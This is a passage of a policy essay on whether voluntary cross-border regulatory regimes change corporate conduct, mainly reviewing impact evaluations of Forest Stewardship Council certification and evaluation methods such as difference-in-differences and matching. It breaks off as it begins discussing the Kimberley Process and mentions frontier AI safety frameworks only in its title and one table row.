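# Private Rules Across Borders: Whether Voluntary Regimes Change Corporate Conduct, and What That Implies for AI Safety Frameworks

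## What private regulation across borders is and how its effects are measured

Transnational private regulation consists of cross-border rules for business conduct that are written, monitored or enforced mainly by companies, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) or industry bodies. A logging company in Indonesia that wants to sell to European retailers, for example, may have to follow forestry rules that no parliament passed. A private firm inspects its forest and can withdraw the approval that lets the company label its timber as compliant. Similar arrangements cover bank loans, factory labor, food, credit and internet domain names. In *Transnational private regulation*, Verbruggen and Paiement (2017) describe the law merchant, the customs medieval traders applied to one another, as arguably the oldest example, but they date the modern spread of such rules to the two decades before they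 wrote.

Scholars disagree about where these rules come from. In the common account, as Verbruggen and Paiement summarize it, global markets needed common rules and governments failed to supply them. The sociologist Tim Bartley argues instead that private certification of factories and forests grew out of political conflict over how to regulate global business, and out of the compromises that followed. If Bartley is right, a scheme took the form its founders could agree on, and there is little reason to presume that this was the form most likely to change conduct.

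A voluntary regime is a set of rules that no law requires a company to adopt, along with any checks and penalties attached to them. Abbott and Snidal's *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010) points out that NGO pressure, customers' requirements and industry association rules can still make such norms mandatory in practice.

People have long disputed whether these regimes improve conduct. Critics suspect that companies use membership in many of them to gain reputation or ward off regulation without a matching change in what they do. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where the leading developers have written frontier AI safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. These frameworks are only a few years old, while private rules on timber, chemicals and factory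 labor have a record going back decades.

### Who sets the rules, checks, publishes and punishes

Scott, in *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, divides any regulatory regime into norms, monitoring, and some means of correcting conduct that departs from the norms. Publication of results is worth treating separately because private regimes differ so much on it. Scott observes that private enforcement mostly happens out of public view, which hurts its credibility.

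The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose forest label dates from 1993, illustrates all four tasks. Its members sit in three chambers, which *Assessing Effectiveness of International Private Regulations in the CSR Arena* (Scheltema, 2014) describes as representing social, environmental and economic organizations with equal weight on the board. *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification* (Romero, Sills and colleagues, 2017) describes two levels of checking. Auditors from a certifying body read a forest company's documents, talk to its managers and workers, and hold open workshops. If satisfied, the body grants certification, a written assurance from an outside body that a product, site or company meets a standard. A separate organization handles accreditation, the approval and checking of certifiers. The FSC requires a public summary of each audit on its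 website. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate when a company breaks the rules.

The forest company chooses and pays its certifier. This arrangement is called the client-pays model, or issuer-pays in credit ratings.

Penalties in private regimes range from warnings to fines to expulsion. In the diamond exchanges that Scott describes, a trader who ignores an arbitration ruling may have his photograph posted in every member exchange in the world. This works because a diamond trader has nowhere else to trade. Scott expects gentle enforcement where a regime depends on its members more than they depend on it.

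The regimes in the following sections divide the work differently. The FSC certifies forests. In the Kimberley Process, governments work with the diamond industry and NGOs to try to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of legal trade. Banks that adopt the Equator Principles agree to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before they lend. Clothing and electronics brands impose labor codes on their supplier factories. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates domain names and uses contracts to bind the companies that sell them. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety program, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them.

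| Regime | Sets rules | Checks | Publishes results | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Members in three chambers | Accredited certifiers | FSC, as audit summaries | Certifier withdraws certificate |
| Kimberley Process | Governments, with industry and NGO observers | National authorities and visiting peers | Governments | Governments, by consensus |
| Equator Principles | Member banks | Each bank, with consultants on riskier projects | Each bank | Bank, under the loan contract |
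| Labor codes | Brands, sometimes with NGOs or unions | Mostly hired audit firms | Varies by code | Brand cuts orders |
| Credit ratings | Each agency | The agency's analysts | The agency | Investors charge more or stay away |
| ICANN | Its board, on proposals from industry and user groups | ICANN staff | ICANN | ICANN ends the contract |
| Responsible Care | Chemical industry associations | Companies, later also outside auditors | Associations and companies | Association expels |
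| INPO | INPO | Teams of staff and industry peers | INPO, to members only | Pressure from fellow executives |
| Frontier AI safety frameworks | The developer | The developer, plus outside testers it admits | The developer | No outside private body |

The Kimberley Process is a borderline case because governments hold the decisive votes. Abbott and Snidal handle such cases by plotting each scheme on a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at its corners, and many schemes fall in the interior. A scheme's position can also change over time. Several standards on minerals and timber have undergone hardening, in which legislators turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty or attach legal penalties to it. The new duty is often due diligence, which requires a company to look for, prevent and report harm in its own operations and its suppliers'.

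### Why companies join

Buyers often leave firms no choice but to follow private rules. Large supermarket chains require growers to meet private food standards, and Scott notes that a small supplier may depend on one or two such customers for nearly all its sales. Campaigners also put pressure on firms, usually by targeting well-known brands. Abbott and Snidal cite the campaigns over labor conditions at Nike's suppliers and over the timber that retailers sold. Lenders and investors can attach conditions to their money, and Scheltema observes that many loan agreements incorporate the guidelines of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private-sector lending.

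Firms also fear legislation, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the most obvious pressure. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model self-regulation as a way to deter it. Consumers must spend time and money to organize for a new law, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that the effort no longer seems worthwhile. In data on toxic chemicals, they found that firms cut releases more where the threat of regulation was greater. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, which might also influence firms in other ways, such as through local protest, so the result supports the theory but does not rule out other explanations.

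None of these motives requires a company to change anything after it joins, so a regime can have many members without having changed their conduct. Blackman and Rivera (2011), in *Producer-Level Benefits of Sustainability Certification*, argue that producers who already meet a standard have strong reasons to join, because they collect the price premium without spending anything on improvements. A company that falls well short of the standard can also gain if the checks are weak. Abbott and Snidal report that some firms tried to avert mandatory rules with largely symbolic codes, some of which critics later exposed as shams.

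### A policy, a change in conduct, a change in the world

Claims that a regime "works" often fail to distinguish between adoption, changes in conduct and impact. A company adopts a regime when it signs a code, publishes a policy or obtains a certificate. It changes its conduct when it acts differently, such as by fitting fire doors or leaving trees standing along a stream. Impact is the change in the world that the rules exist to bring about, such as less deforestation or fewer deaths among workers.

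A regime can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Blackman and Rivera's review includes clear examples from coffee. Arnould, Plastina and Ball found that fair-trade certification raised the price and volume of the coffee that farmers sold but had no effect on education or health. Philpott and colleagues counted ant and bird species and found no more on certified farms than on uncertified ones. Looking only at certificates, or only at prices, would have made both schemes seem more effective.

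Evidence costs the least to collect at the adoption stage and the most at the impact stage, with audits in between, so company reports tend to be full of evidence about adoption. Romero and colleagues distinguish a process evaluation, which checks whether auditors and accreditors did their jobs as the scheme prescribes, from an impact evaluation, which checks whether the scheme changed anything. They concede that some people need only part of this information. A furniture retailer may be content to know that its timber came from a well-run forest, whether or not the FSC made it well run. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a voluntary regime in place of a law needs to know whether the regime caused the change.

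The relevant quantity is the additional effect, the part of a change in conduct or results that the regime caused. To find it, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same company or place without the regime. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it.

### Selection effects, and a worked example

Two simple ways of estimating a regime's effect are unreliable. An evaluator can compare members before and after they joined, which assumes that nothing else changed. If world coffee prices rose in those years, certified farmers would have earned more even without certification. The evaluator can instead compare members with non-members, which assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, and they seldom are. Farmers who already protect their soil have less to change to get organic certification, so certified farms may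 show less erosion even if certification had no effect. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined and that an observer mistakes for an effect of joining. Romero and colleagues note that selection can occur at two stages in forest certification, since the same traits may influence both whether a company applies and whether it passes.

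Selection usually makes a regime look more effective than it is, but it can also make it look less effective. If the worst polluters in an industry join to deflect criticism, members will look worse than non-members even where membership has reduced their pollution.

Suppose that certified forests lose 2% of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 5%, and that before certification the same two groups lost 3% and 6%.

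| Invented data | Yearly loss before | Yearly loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Uncertified forests | 6% | 5% | −1 point |
| Gap between them | 3 points | 3 points | 0 |

Comparing the two groups today suggests that certification reduces annual forest loss by 3 percentage points, or 3,000 hectares in a forest of 100,000. Comparing the certified forests before and after certification suggests a reduction of 1 point. But the uncertified forests also improved by 1 point, perhaps because timber prices fell. Subtracting that change from the improvement in the certified forests gives an additional effect of zero: (2 − 3) − (5 − 6) = 0. The 3-point gap between the groups existed before any forest was certified.

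That calculation is a design called difference-in-differences. It removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without certification. That assumption can be wrong, for example if a new road was about to open the certified forests to illegal loggers. Without certification, their losses might then have risen to 4%, and the calculation would miss the 2 points of loss that the certificate prevented. The result also depends on whether changes are compared in percentage points or in proportion. The uncertified forests cut their losses by a sixth. If the certified forests would have done the same without certification, their losses would have fallen to 2.5%, and the estimated effect of certification would be half a point. A careful evaluator therefore checks several earlier years to see whether losses in the two groups had been changing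 by the same number of points or by the same proportion.

With matching, the evaluator instead pairs each certified forest with an uncertified one of similar size, slope, access and history, and discards the rest. In the example, this would mean finding uncertified forests that also used to lose 3% a year. Matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. Blackman and Rivera give management skill as the typical case, since a good manager may both seek a certificate and run a better operation. For this reason, evaluators often combine matching with difference-in-differences. Ibanez and Blackman did so with farm survey data in *Environmental and Economic Impacts of Growing Certified Organic Coffee in Colombia*. They found that certification improved growers' environmental performance, so careful studies can still show an effect.

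Synthetic control suits cases where a single country or company joins and no non-member is a good match. The evaluator builds a weighted average of non-members that closely tracked the member's record before it joined, then uses that average's later record to estimate what the member would have done had it not joined. The method needs a long run of earlier data, and its estimate is unreliable if some other shock affects only the member.

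Another approach, instrumental variables, uses a factor (the instrument) that affects how likely a producer is to join but affects the outcome only through joining. The distance from a farm to the certifier's office might be one. Credible instruments are rare, and the method estimates the effect only for producers whose decision to join depended on the instrument.

A randomized trial deals with selection most directly, because a lottery among qualified applicants decides who joins and the two groups differ only by chance. Blackman and Rivera suggest certifying everyone who qualifies but making a random sample wait a year or two. Such trials have to start before the regime spreads. Romero and colleagues write that the FSC's founders planned no rigorous evaluation, so nobody collected baseline data. A regime that already includes most of the world's large project lenders has few left to randomize.

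Most of the older studies do not meet these standards and could not have shown whether a scheme worked. Blackman and Rivera's 2011 review found 46 published studies of certified bananas, coffee, fish, forest products and tourism, of which 11 built a credible counterfactual. Four of the 11 found benefits, all of them economic. Only two examined environmental effects, both at American ski resorts, and neither found an improvement. No study in the set used a randomized trial or difference-in-differences. Methods have improved since that review.

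### What the designs miss

All of these methods need a comparison group that the regime doesn't affect, but often the regime affects both groups. Suppose the uncertified forests in the example improved from 6% to 5% because their managers copied certified neighbors. The regime then helped both groups, yet the calculated effect is still zero. The opposite error occurs if loggers shut out of certified forests move to uncertified ones nearby, because the damage they do there makes the certified forests look better by comparison. Romero and colleagues mention that such spillovers are hard to control for even in a careful field study of certified logging in Central Africa.

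The effect of a safety program is hard to measure when the disasters it aims to prevent are rare. If 100 plants each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year (the numbers are again invented), the chance of no accident at any of them over ten years is about 37%. A program that halves the risk, which would be a very large achievement, raises that chance to about 61%. A decade without accidents is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the program as without it, so it is weak evidence that the program works. Evaluators instead use more frequent events, such as small leaks or emergency shutdowns, and must assume that whatever prevents those also prevents catastrophes.

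The hardest effect to measure is the loss of a law that would have passed if the voluntary regime had not existed. Members and non-members both operate without that law, so comparing them cannot show the effect of its absence. A regime could have an additional effect on its members and still leave the public worse off than the law would have.

Experiments suggest that private regulation can displace public regulation, within limits. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to news of voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that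 announcements of changed corporate practice can raise public support for legislation, with effects that differ by political orientation. The findings may be compatible if action by a few companies draws attention to a problem, while action by a whole industry makes it look solved. Both teams measured attitudes rather than legislative outcomes, however, so evidence that a particular regime displaced a law has to come from the legislative record.

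## The Forest Stewardship Council and what evaluations of certified forests found

Forest certification is easier for outsiders to evaluate than most private regimes. Satellites photograph both certified and uncertified forests, so researchers can measure tree loss without relying on company reports. The FSC has also operated for more than thirty years. Even so, the findings conflict, and the best-known favorable ones are weaker than they appear from their headline numbers.

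### How the council works

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a convention against tropical deforestation. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was founded the following year. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) describes it as a voluntary, market-based response to that failure. The FSC's three chambers have equal voting power, so neither timber companies nor conservation groups can pass a rule on their own.

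The members have agreed on ten principles, which cover compliance with national law, workers' rights, the land rights of indigenous peoples, and the protection of forests with high conservation value. Each principle has several criteria, and national versions of the standard add indicators that an auditor can check on site. Brazil's version has 55 criteria and about 200 indicators, according to *Scientists urge revision of sustainable forest product certification indicators* (Forests, Trees and Agroforestry).

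A certificate lasts five years, and the certifier inspects the forest every year. If its auditors find a breach, they issue a corrective action request, which lists what the company must change to get or keep the certificate.

The forest certificate covers only the forest, so sawmills, manufacturers and traders that later handle the wood need a separate chain-of-custody certificate. For this, they keep records showing that they did not sell more certified wood than they bought. A third certificate, for "controlled wood", lets companies mix certified timber with some kinds of uncertified timber, so a labeled table can contain wood from a forest that never met the full standard.

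The FSC relies on accreditation to counter the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay the certifiers that audit them. Its accreditation body, Assurance Services International, can suspend a certifier.

The FSC also has rivals. The American timber and paper industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the 1990s, and European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. A company that finds the FSC too demanding can switch to one of these labels, which limits how far the FSC can tighten its rules without losing forests. The FSC's reputation for being stricter may not mean better results everywhere. Blackman and colleagues, in their review of the literature, report that Nordén, Coria and Villalobos found that in Sweden neither the FSC nor its European rival reduced breaches of the rules on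 forests with high conservation value.

### What auditors told companies to change

Corrective action requests offer a cheap first test. If auditors mostly ask for new paperwork, certification probably changes little in the forest.

Researchers disagree about what these requests contain. The most favorable study in the review by Blackman and colleagues is Newsom and Hewitt's, which sampled 129 certified operations in 21 countries and found that most requests called for substantive changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance, whose SmartWood program had certified the operations, published the study. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage reviewed more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican operations and found that most concerned minor procedural matters, more often social, economic or legal than environmental. Nebel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Bolivia, where they thought certified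 companies had been top performers before certification.

Peña-Claros and colleagues looked for progress over time at 123 operations in ten Latin American and Caribbean countries. Auditors raised a given issue less often when they renewed a certificate than when they first granted it. This could mean that companies improved, or that the weaker ones dropped out before renewal. Many companies do drop out. At least 100 Mexican forest operations had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 certificates were active when Blackman and colleagues wrote.

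None of these studies has a comparison group, so they can't rule out that a company had already planned the change. A company may also meet a request on paper without changing anything in the forest.

### Whether certified forests kept more of their trees

The most cited favorable result comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, studied four logging concessions that obtained certificates between 2005 and 2007. They matched 67 villages that overlapped these concessions to 33 similar villages in uncertified ones and compared the two groups in 2000, 2006 and 2008. They estimate that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31%.

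The deforestation figure measures how much more the change in forest cover improved in certified villages than in comparison villages. It does not mean that certified villages ended up with 5 points more forest. Miteva and colleagues measured how much the change in forest cover from 2006 to 2008 improved on the change from 2000 to 2006. Both groups of villages lost forest before 2006 and did better afterward, but the improvement was 4.97 points larger in the certified villages, with a standard error of 2.90. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 10.7 points, which includes zero.

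The formula printed in the paper also compares a six-year period with a two-year period without converting either change to a yearly rate. Suppose the certified villages had lost 1.25 points of forest a year more than their matches both before and after certification. They would have lost 7.5 points more in the first period and 2.5 points more in the second, and the formula would show a 5-point gain from certification even though nothing had changed. Miteva and colleagues matched villages on slope, poverty, distance to markets and other traits, which makes such a difference in trends less likely, but the estimate is valid only if there was none. The 67 villages also belong to only four concessions and share their managers and auditors, so they provide less independent information than their number implies.

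The pollution estimate is more precise, though it uses the same subtraction. It comes from village leaders' yes-or-no answers in a government census, and the "31%" is a difference of 31 percentage points in those answers. Miteva and colleagues found no significant reduction in the number of forest fires. They suggest the fires may have become less intense, but they could not test this.

In *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, Rana and Sills (2017) used a different method to study ten certified forest units, including three of the four concessions discussed above. Three of the units were in Brazil, three in Gabon and four in Kalimantan. For each unit, they built a synthetic control from uncertified units and followed both from the year of certification to 2012. In most years the certified unit lost less forest than its synthetic control, but the difference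 was seldom distinguishable from zero.

Only three of the ten units had a synthetic control that closely matched their forest loss before certification. In those three, certification appeared to reduce forest loss in the first year afterward and again in 2012, and the effects were statistically significant for the units in Brazil and Indonesia. This is mildly encouraging, but picking two years from a longer series makes a chance finding more likely.

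Blackman and colleagues studied a much larger sample in Mexico, using yearly satellite data for 2001–2012 on 64 forest units that held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. They compared each unit with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between units, such as a community's long-standing attitude to its forest. They repeated the analysis with only the best-matched uncertified units, and again with only the 64 certified ones, using the years without a certificate as the comparison.

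None of the three versions showed a detectable effect. The estimates were for slightly more clearing under certification, by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points a year against an average loss of about 0.11% a year, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. For the matched sample, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly a quarter less clearing to 80% more. Because the paper's figures are heavily rounded, a reduction of up to 40% might also be consistent with the data. The Mexican result therefore rules out a very large benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

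Blackman and colleagues also tested for effects that an average could hide. They looked at the two years before certification, when a company might already be preparing, and at each year after it. They analyzed northern Mexico, where companies wanted access to European buyers, separately from the south, where government agencies and donors subsidized certification. They found no significant effect in any of these tests. Clearing seemed to jump in the fourth year of a certificate and fall in the fifth, just before renewal, as if managers were clearing forest ahead of the audit, but this pattern was not statistically significant either.

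They acknowledged that certification might protect forests in a way their data couldn't show. Their satellite measure recorded clearing but not degradation, in which loggers damage a forest without clearing it. In *When do extraction rights help forests?*, Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since used data on both from the Peruvian Amazon. They analyzed three logging regions separately in case an average concealed a local benefit. Certification reduced neither deforestation nor degradation in any of them. These results don't settle the question for Mexico, but they make the degradation explanation less persuasive.

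Results from the Brazilian Amazon are more favorable. In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) followed forests in the states of Pará and Rondônia from 2001 to 2019. They compared small squares of certified forest with similar squares in forests that the authorities had designated for sustainable logging but that had no certificate at the time. According to the FSC's account of the study, they matched the squares on traits that included distance from roads, sawmills and cities. Certified forests differed systematically from the others before certification. After accounting for this, Rana and Sills still found that certification lowered the probability of deforestation, though the result did not fully hold in every region. The study deserves more weight than the Kalimantan study because it has a longer follow-up.

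The other positive case is Chile, where Heilmayr and Lambin found that FSC certification reduced deforestation. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, cite a review by Komives and colleagues that found mounting evidence of no effect on forest cover, with the Chile study as the exception. The main concern in Chile was landowners who replaced natural forest with timber plantations. A certified company makes that decision itself, but it may not control the farmers and illegal loggers who do much of the clearing in the tropics.

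### The Congo Basin, and what a certificate adds to the law

The largest effect in the study by Tritsch and colleagues came from something the law already requires, but supporters of certification often cite the study as evidence that certification saves African forests.

Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Gabon and the Republic of Congo require logging companies to prepare a forest management plan. The plan divides a concession into areas for logging, conservation and village use, and sets a rotation, usually of 25 to 30 years, so that each logged area can regrow before loggers return. A company needs an approved plan before it can apply for an FSC certificate, so every certified concession in the study also had an approved plan.

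Tritsch and colleagues matched concessions on ten traits, including size, slope, timber density and distance to roads and settlements, and compared how much forest each group lost between 2000 and 2010.

| Concessions | Compared with | Forest loss, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approved 2000–2005 | No approved plan | 74% lower |
| Plan approved 2006–2010 | No approved plan | No detectable difference |
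| FSC certificate and plan | No approved plan | 48% lower |
| FSC certificate and plan | Plan but no certificate | No detectable difference |

The first figure means that concessions with an early plan lost on average 681 hectares less than similar concessions without one, which lost 921 hectares. The 48% figure for certified concessions is less certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level. It also combines the effect of the certificate with that of the plan. Only the last row isolates the certificate's additional effect, which Tritsch and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

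The first and third rows use different groups of uncertified concessions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The 48% therefore doesn't show that certification made the plans less effective. The last row doesn't prove there was no effect, because only 25 concessions held certificates, none for more than five years. Tritsch and colleagues urge caution about this comparison.

There is also reason to doubt that the plans caused the full 74%. Companies had three years to prepare a plan, but on average nine years passed between the logging permit and the plan's approval, and only 5% of concessions met the deadline. Companies in effect chose when to comply. Those that complied early may have been more careful or better financed, which could also have protected their forests. Tritsch and colleagues checked this by comparing how deforestation changed between the 1990s and the 2000s.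 It fell more in the concessions with early plans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Brandt and colleagues had earlier reported more deforestation in six Congolese concessions with plans than in similar ones without, but Karsenty and colleagues disputed this finding.

The location of the reduction does support the idea that the plans caused it. Within the concessions, the reduction appeared near settlements, roads and previously cleared land. There was no detectable difference in more remote areas. This pattern fits the idea that companies with plans closed old logging roads and kept farming within agreed areas, since such measures would matter in the places where the reduction appeared.

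Certification could have helped in two ways that this comparison would miss. Governments in the region have few inspectors, so a company may not follow its plan even after it is approved. Yearly visits from an outside auditor might make the company follow it, and over a longer period certified concessions might show less deforestation than uncertified ones. A company that wants a certificate might also finish its plan sooner, so part of the plan's benefit would be due to certification. Both ideas are plausible, but the study doesn't provide evidence for either. Its figures suggest that a government that wants less deforestation has more reason to get the remaining concessions to complete their plans than to promote certification.

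### Wildlife and logging practice

Tree cover is a crude measure of how a company treats a forest. Tropical loggers usually take a few valuable trees and leave the rest standing. The worst damage often comes from hunters who use the new logging roads, and they can wipe out a forest's large animals while its canopy stays intact.

For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues counted animals using cameras placed at 474 points in 14 concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2021. They paired each of the seven certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one on similar terrain. The cameras took almost 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

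Mammals passed the cameras 1.5 times as often in certified concessions. There was no difference for animals under 10 kilograms, but those over 100 kilograms appeared 2.7 times as often and forest elephants 2.5 times as often. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions. If certified companies had reduced hunting, one would expect large animals to benefit most, because hunters prefer them and they breed slowly. The FSC's rules give companies ways to reduce hunting, which include closing old roads, banning the transport of wild meat, supplying workers with other meat and paying for patrols.

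This is the best evidence that certified forests are in better condition than their neighbors, but it is weaker evidence that certification is the reason. Zwerts and colleagues had no counts from before certification, and the five certified companies may have employed rangers before they applied. One certified company refused them access. Elephants also avoid places where people shoot at them, and their ranges can span several concessions. If some moved from an uncertified concession to the certified one next door, the comparison would count them twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second. The certified forests would still have given these elephants a refuge, but the comparison would overestimate how many elephants certification saved.

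Satellite data also provide some evidence on logging practice. Rana and Sills (2017) separated small patches of tree loss in Brazil, which probably came from logging, from large patches that looked like new farmland. Certification reduced loss in small patches in every year after it began but had no consistent effect on loss in large ones. The FSC requires loggers to plan their trails and fell trees in ways that spare the surrounding forest, so auditors may well have changed how companies cut timber without stopping outsiders from clearing land.

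In Kalimantan, by contrast, Miteva and colleagues found that certification increased perforation, meaning gaps inside otherwise continuous forest, by nearly 4 square kilometers per village, which they attribute to selective logging. In Honduras, according to a review by Blackman and colleagues, Kukkonen and colleagues found gentler practices on certified plots but fewer young trees growing back. Some commercial species need large openings to regenerate, so a rule that limits damage now can reduce later harvests.

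### Workers and villages

The FSC promises to benefit people as well as forests, but researchers have tested its effects on people much less. Miteva and colleagues have the broadest results. Compared with matched villages, the certified villages in Kalimantan became 33 percentage points less likely to rely mainly on firewood and 32 points less likely to report respiratory infections. They also had fewer malnourished people in 2008, about 0.3 per village compared with 0.9. Street lighting and the number of health centers did not change detectably.

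The firewood and infection results use the same uneven subtraction as the forest result. Malnutrition was compared in a single year, so the difference could have existed before certification. Miteva and colleagues considered whether poor or sick people had moved away, and found no significant difference in population change. Such a large improvement in health is still surprising within about two years of certification, before companies had visibly built anything. Certified villages were more likely to receive private funding, which is one way certification could have improved health.

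Zwerts and colleagues cite a report in which Cerutti and colleagues found better working and living conditions in certified African concessions, along with more sharing of benefits with neighboring communities. The satellite and camera studies did not measure accidents. Logging is dangerous, and an auditor can check helmets, training records and housing far more easily than changes to a forest boundary, so certification is likely to help with worker safety. Testing that would require injury records from both certified and uncertified companies, covering the periods before and after certification.

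### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers had to work with.

| Study | Certified sample | Time observed after certification | Effect on forest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miteva and colleagues, Kalimantan | 4 concessions | 1 to 3 years | Lower, but uncertain |
| Rana and Sills (2017), three countries | 10 forest units | To 2012 | Mostly not distinguishable from zero |
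| Blackman and colleagues, Mexico | 64 forest units | Up to 15 years or so | None detected |
| Tritsch and colleagues, Congo Basin | 25 concessions | Up to 5 years | None detected beyond the plan |
| Rana and Sills (2024), Brazil | Forests in two states | To 2019 | Lower, though not in every region |

Many certified forests were already losing few trees. The average certified unit in Mexico covered about 19,200 hectares and, at the average rate, would lose some 21 hectares a year. Even if certification stopped all clearing, it would save only those 21 hectares, and detecting a partial reduction amid yearly fluctuations requires a large sample. Large samples are hard to find because relatively few natural tropical forests are certified. Brazil had 6.2 million certified hectares by Forests, Trees and Agroforestry's count, but three quarters of that area was plantations.

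Losses in certified forests are low partly because of which forests join. The NGOs that brought the FSC to Mexico deliberately started with well-managed forests and avoided those with serious deforestation or illegal logging. This was sensible, since early failures would have discredited the new label, but it directed certification toward forests where it had the least to change. The palm oil industry has had the same problem. A 2026 study, *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector*, found that companies largely kept their promises not to clear forest, but that the promises had no additional effect. Earlier research it reviews found that the industry's main label had reduced deforestation mostly on plantations with little forest left.

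Studies with short follow-up could also miss benefits. Management plans in the Congo Basin were detectably associated with lower forest loss only where they had been in force for at least five years. Most of the certificates in the early studies were newer than that, and the study that found a more favorable result in Brazil ran to 2019. Short follow-up alone can't explain the Mexican result, though, because some of those certificates dated from the 1990s.

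Certification may work where the pressure on forests is high and the government is weak, because an outside auditor then has more to prevent. Rana and Sills reach this conclusion in their 2024 paper, and the FSC has promoted it. It would fit the results from Brazil, and perhaps Kalimantan, but it fits less well elsewhere. Southern Mexico lost forest several times faster than the north, and Blackman and colleagues still found no benefit from certification there, although that sample included only 19 certified units. In Peru, uncertified logging concessions reduced deforestation more in regions under heavier pressure, but certification made no difference in any region. The hypothesis is worth testing on new forests, since the evidence for it so far comes mainly from one country.

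Certification has probably not greatly reduced tropical deforestation on average. If it had halved forest loss wherever companies adopted it, the Mexican study would very probably have shown it. Effects on hunting and logging practices are more likely, because a certified company controls these directly and an auditor can see them on a visit.

### Illegal wood under the label

All of these evaluations assume that certified wood comes from certified forests. Journalists and campaigners have found cases where that trust was misplaced.

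In 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and 39 media partners published Deforestation Inc., an investigation of the firms that audit forest products. *Environmental Auditors Approve Green Labels for Products Linked to Deforestation*, in which Heins republished the investigation, reported that these firms approved products linked to deforestation and to logging in conflict zones "with alarming frequency". Their clients then advertised the products as meeting environmental and labor standards. The investigation covered the whole auditing industry, not only the FSC's certifiers.

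Forests & Finance's *Banking on False Promises* (2024) accuses companies of using the FSC and palm oil labels as cover for harmful operations, and warns banks not to treat a certificate as proof that a borrower is safe. Forests & Finance is a coalition that campaigns against the financing of deforestation, and it chose cases to support its argument.

Chain-of-custody audits can miss fraud because each auditor sees only one company's records. A dishonest mill can buy 100 truckloads of certified logs and sell 150 truckloads of planks as certified. Its customer's auditor will see a valid certificate and a correct invoice, while the mill's own auditor will see only the invoices the mill chooses to show. The extra 50 truckloads come to light only if someone compares the mill's sales records with its customers' purchase records. The FSC calls this comparison transaction verification, and it now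 requires certificate holders to cooperate when it or its accreditation body carries one out. These checks target particular products and regions and do not cover every sale.

The FSC's heaviest penalty is disassociation, which bars a company from the whole system, not just from certifying a single site. In 2017 the FSC disassociated from Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian sawmill group, over illegally sourced Romanian timber. This showed that the FSC would expel a large member, but the case began with one NGO's undercover investigation and another's formal complaint, while the group held valid FSC certificates and passed its audits.

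*Tougher FSC certification guidelines would make forest oversight more transparent in Brazil* (2018), from the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR), reports that the label was falling short of some of its aims in Brazil and that the scientists involved wanted the FSC to revise its indicators and audit practices. CIFOR also funded Rana and Sills's 2017 study. Stricter audits would cost more, however, and the recommendations the FSC highlights from the 2024 Brazilian study include simpler procedures, so that more forests can afford to join.

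These cases don't show how much labeled wood is illegal, because investigators go where they already suspect wrongdoing. Laboratories can often identify the species of a piece of wood and sometimes the region where it grew. Testing a random sample of labeled products would therefore give a minimum figure for false claims.

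## The Kimberley Process and conflict diamonds

The Kimberley Process is a hybrid of public and private rules. Governments hold the votes and enforce the rules through their own laws. States choose whether to join, but diamond traders in participating states must comply. The industry adds a voluntary system of warranties that covers the stones after they clear customs. NGO campaigners and diamond companies played a large part in creating the scheme, and it still depends on companies' records, so it offers evidence about private rules as well as public ones.

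### How a campaign led to a scheme run by states

In the 1990s, diamonds helped pay for the wars in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (KP Civil Society Coalition, *A Guide to the Kimberley Process*, 2015). Many of the stones lay in riverbeds, where anyone with a shovel and a sieve could dig for them, and smugglers sold them through neighboring countries. In December 1998 the NGO Global Witness published *A Rough Trade*, a report on how rebel diamonds from Angola reached the world market.

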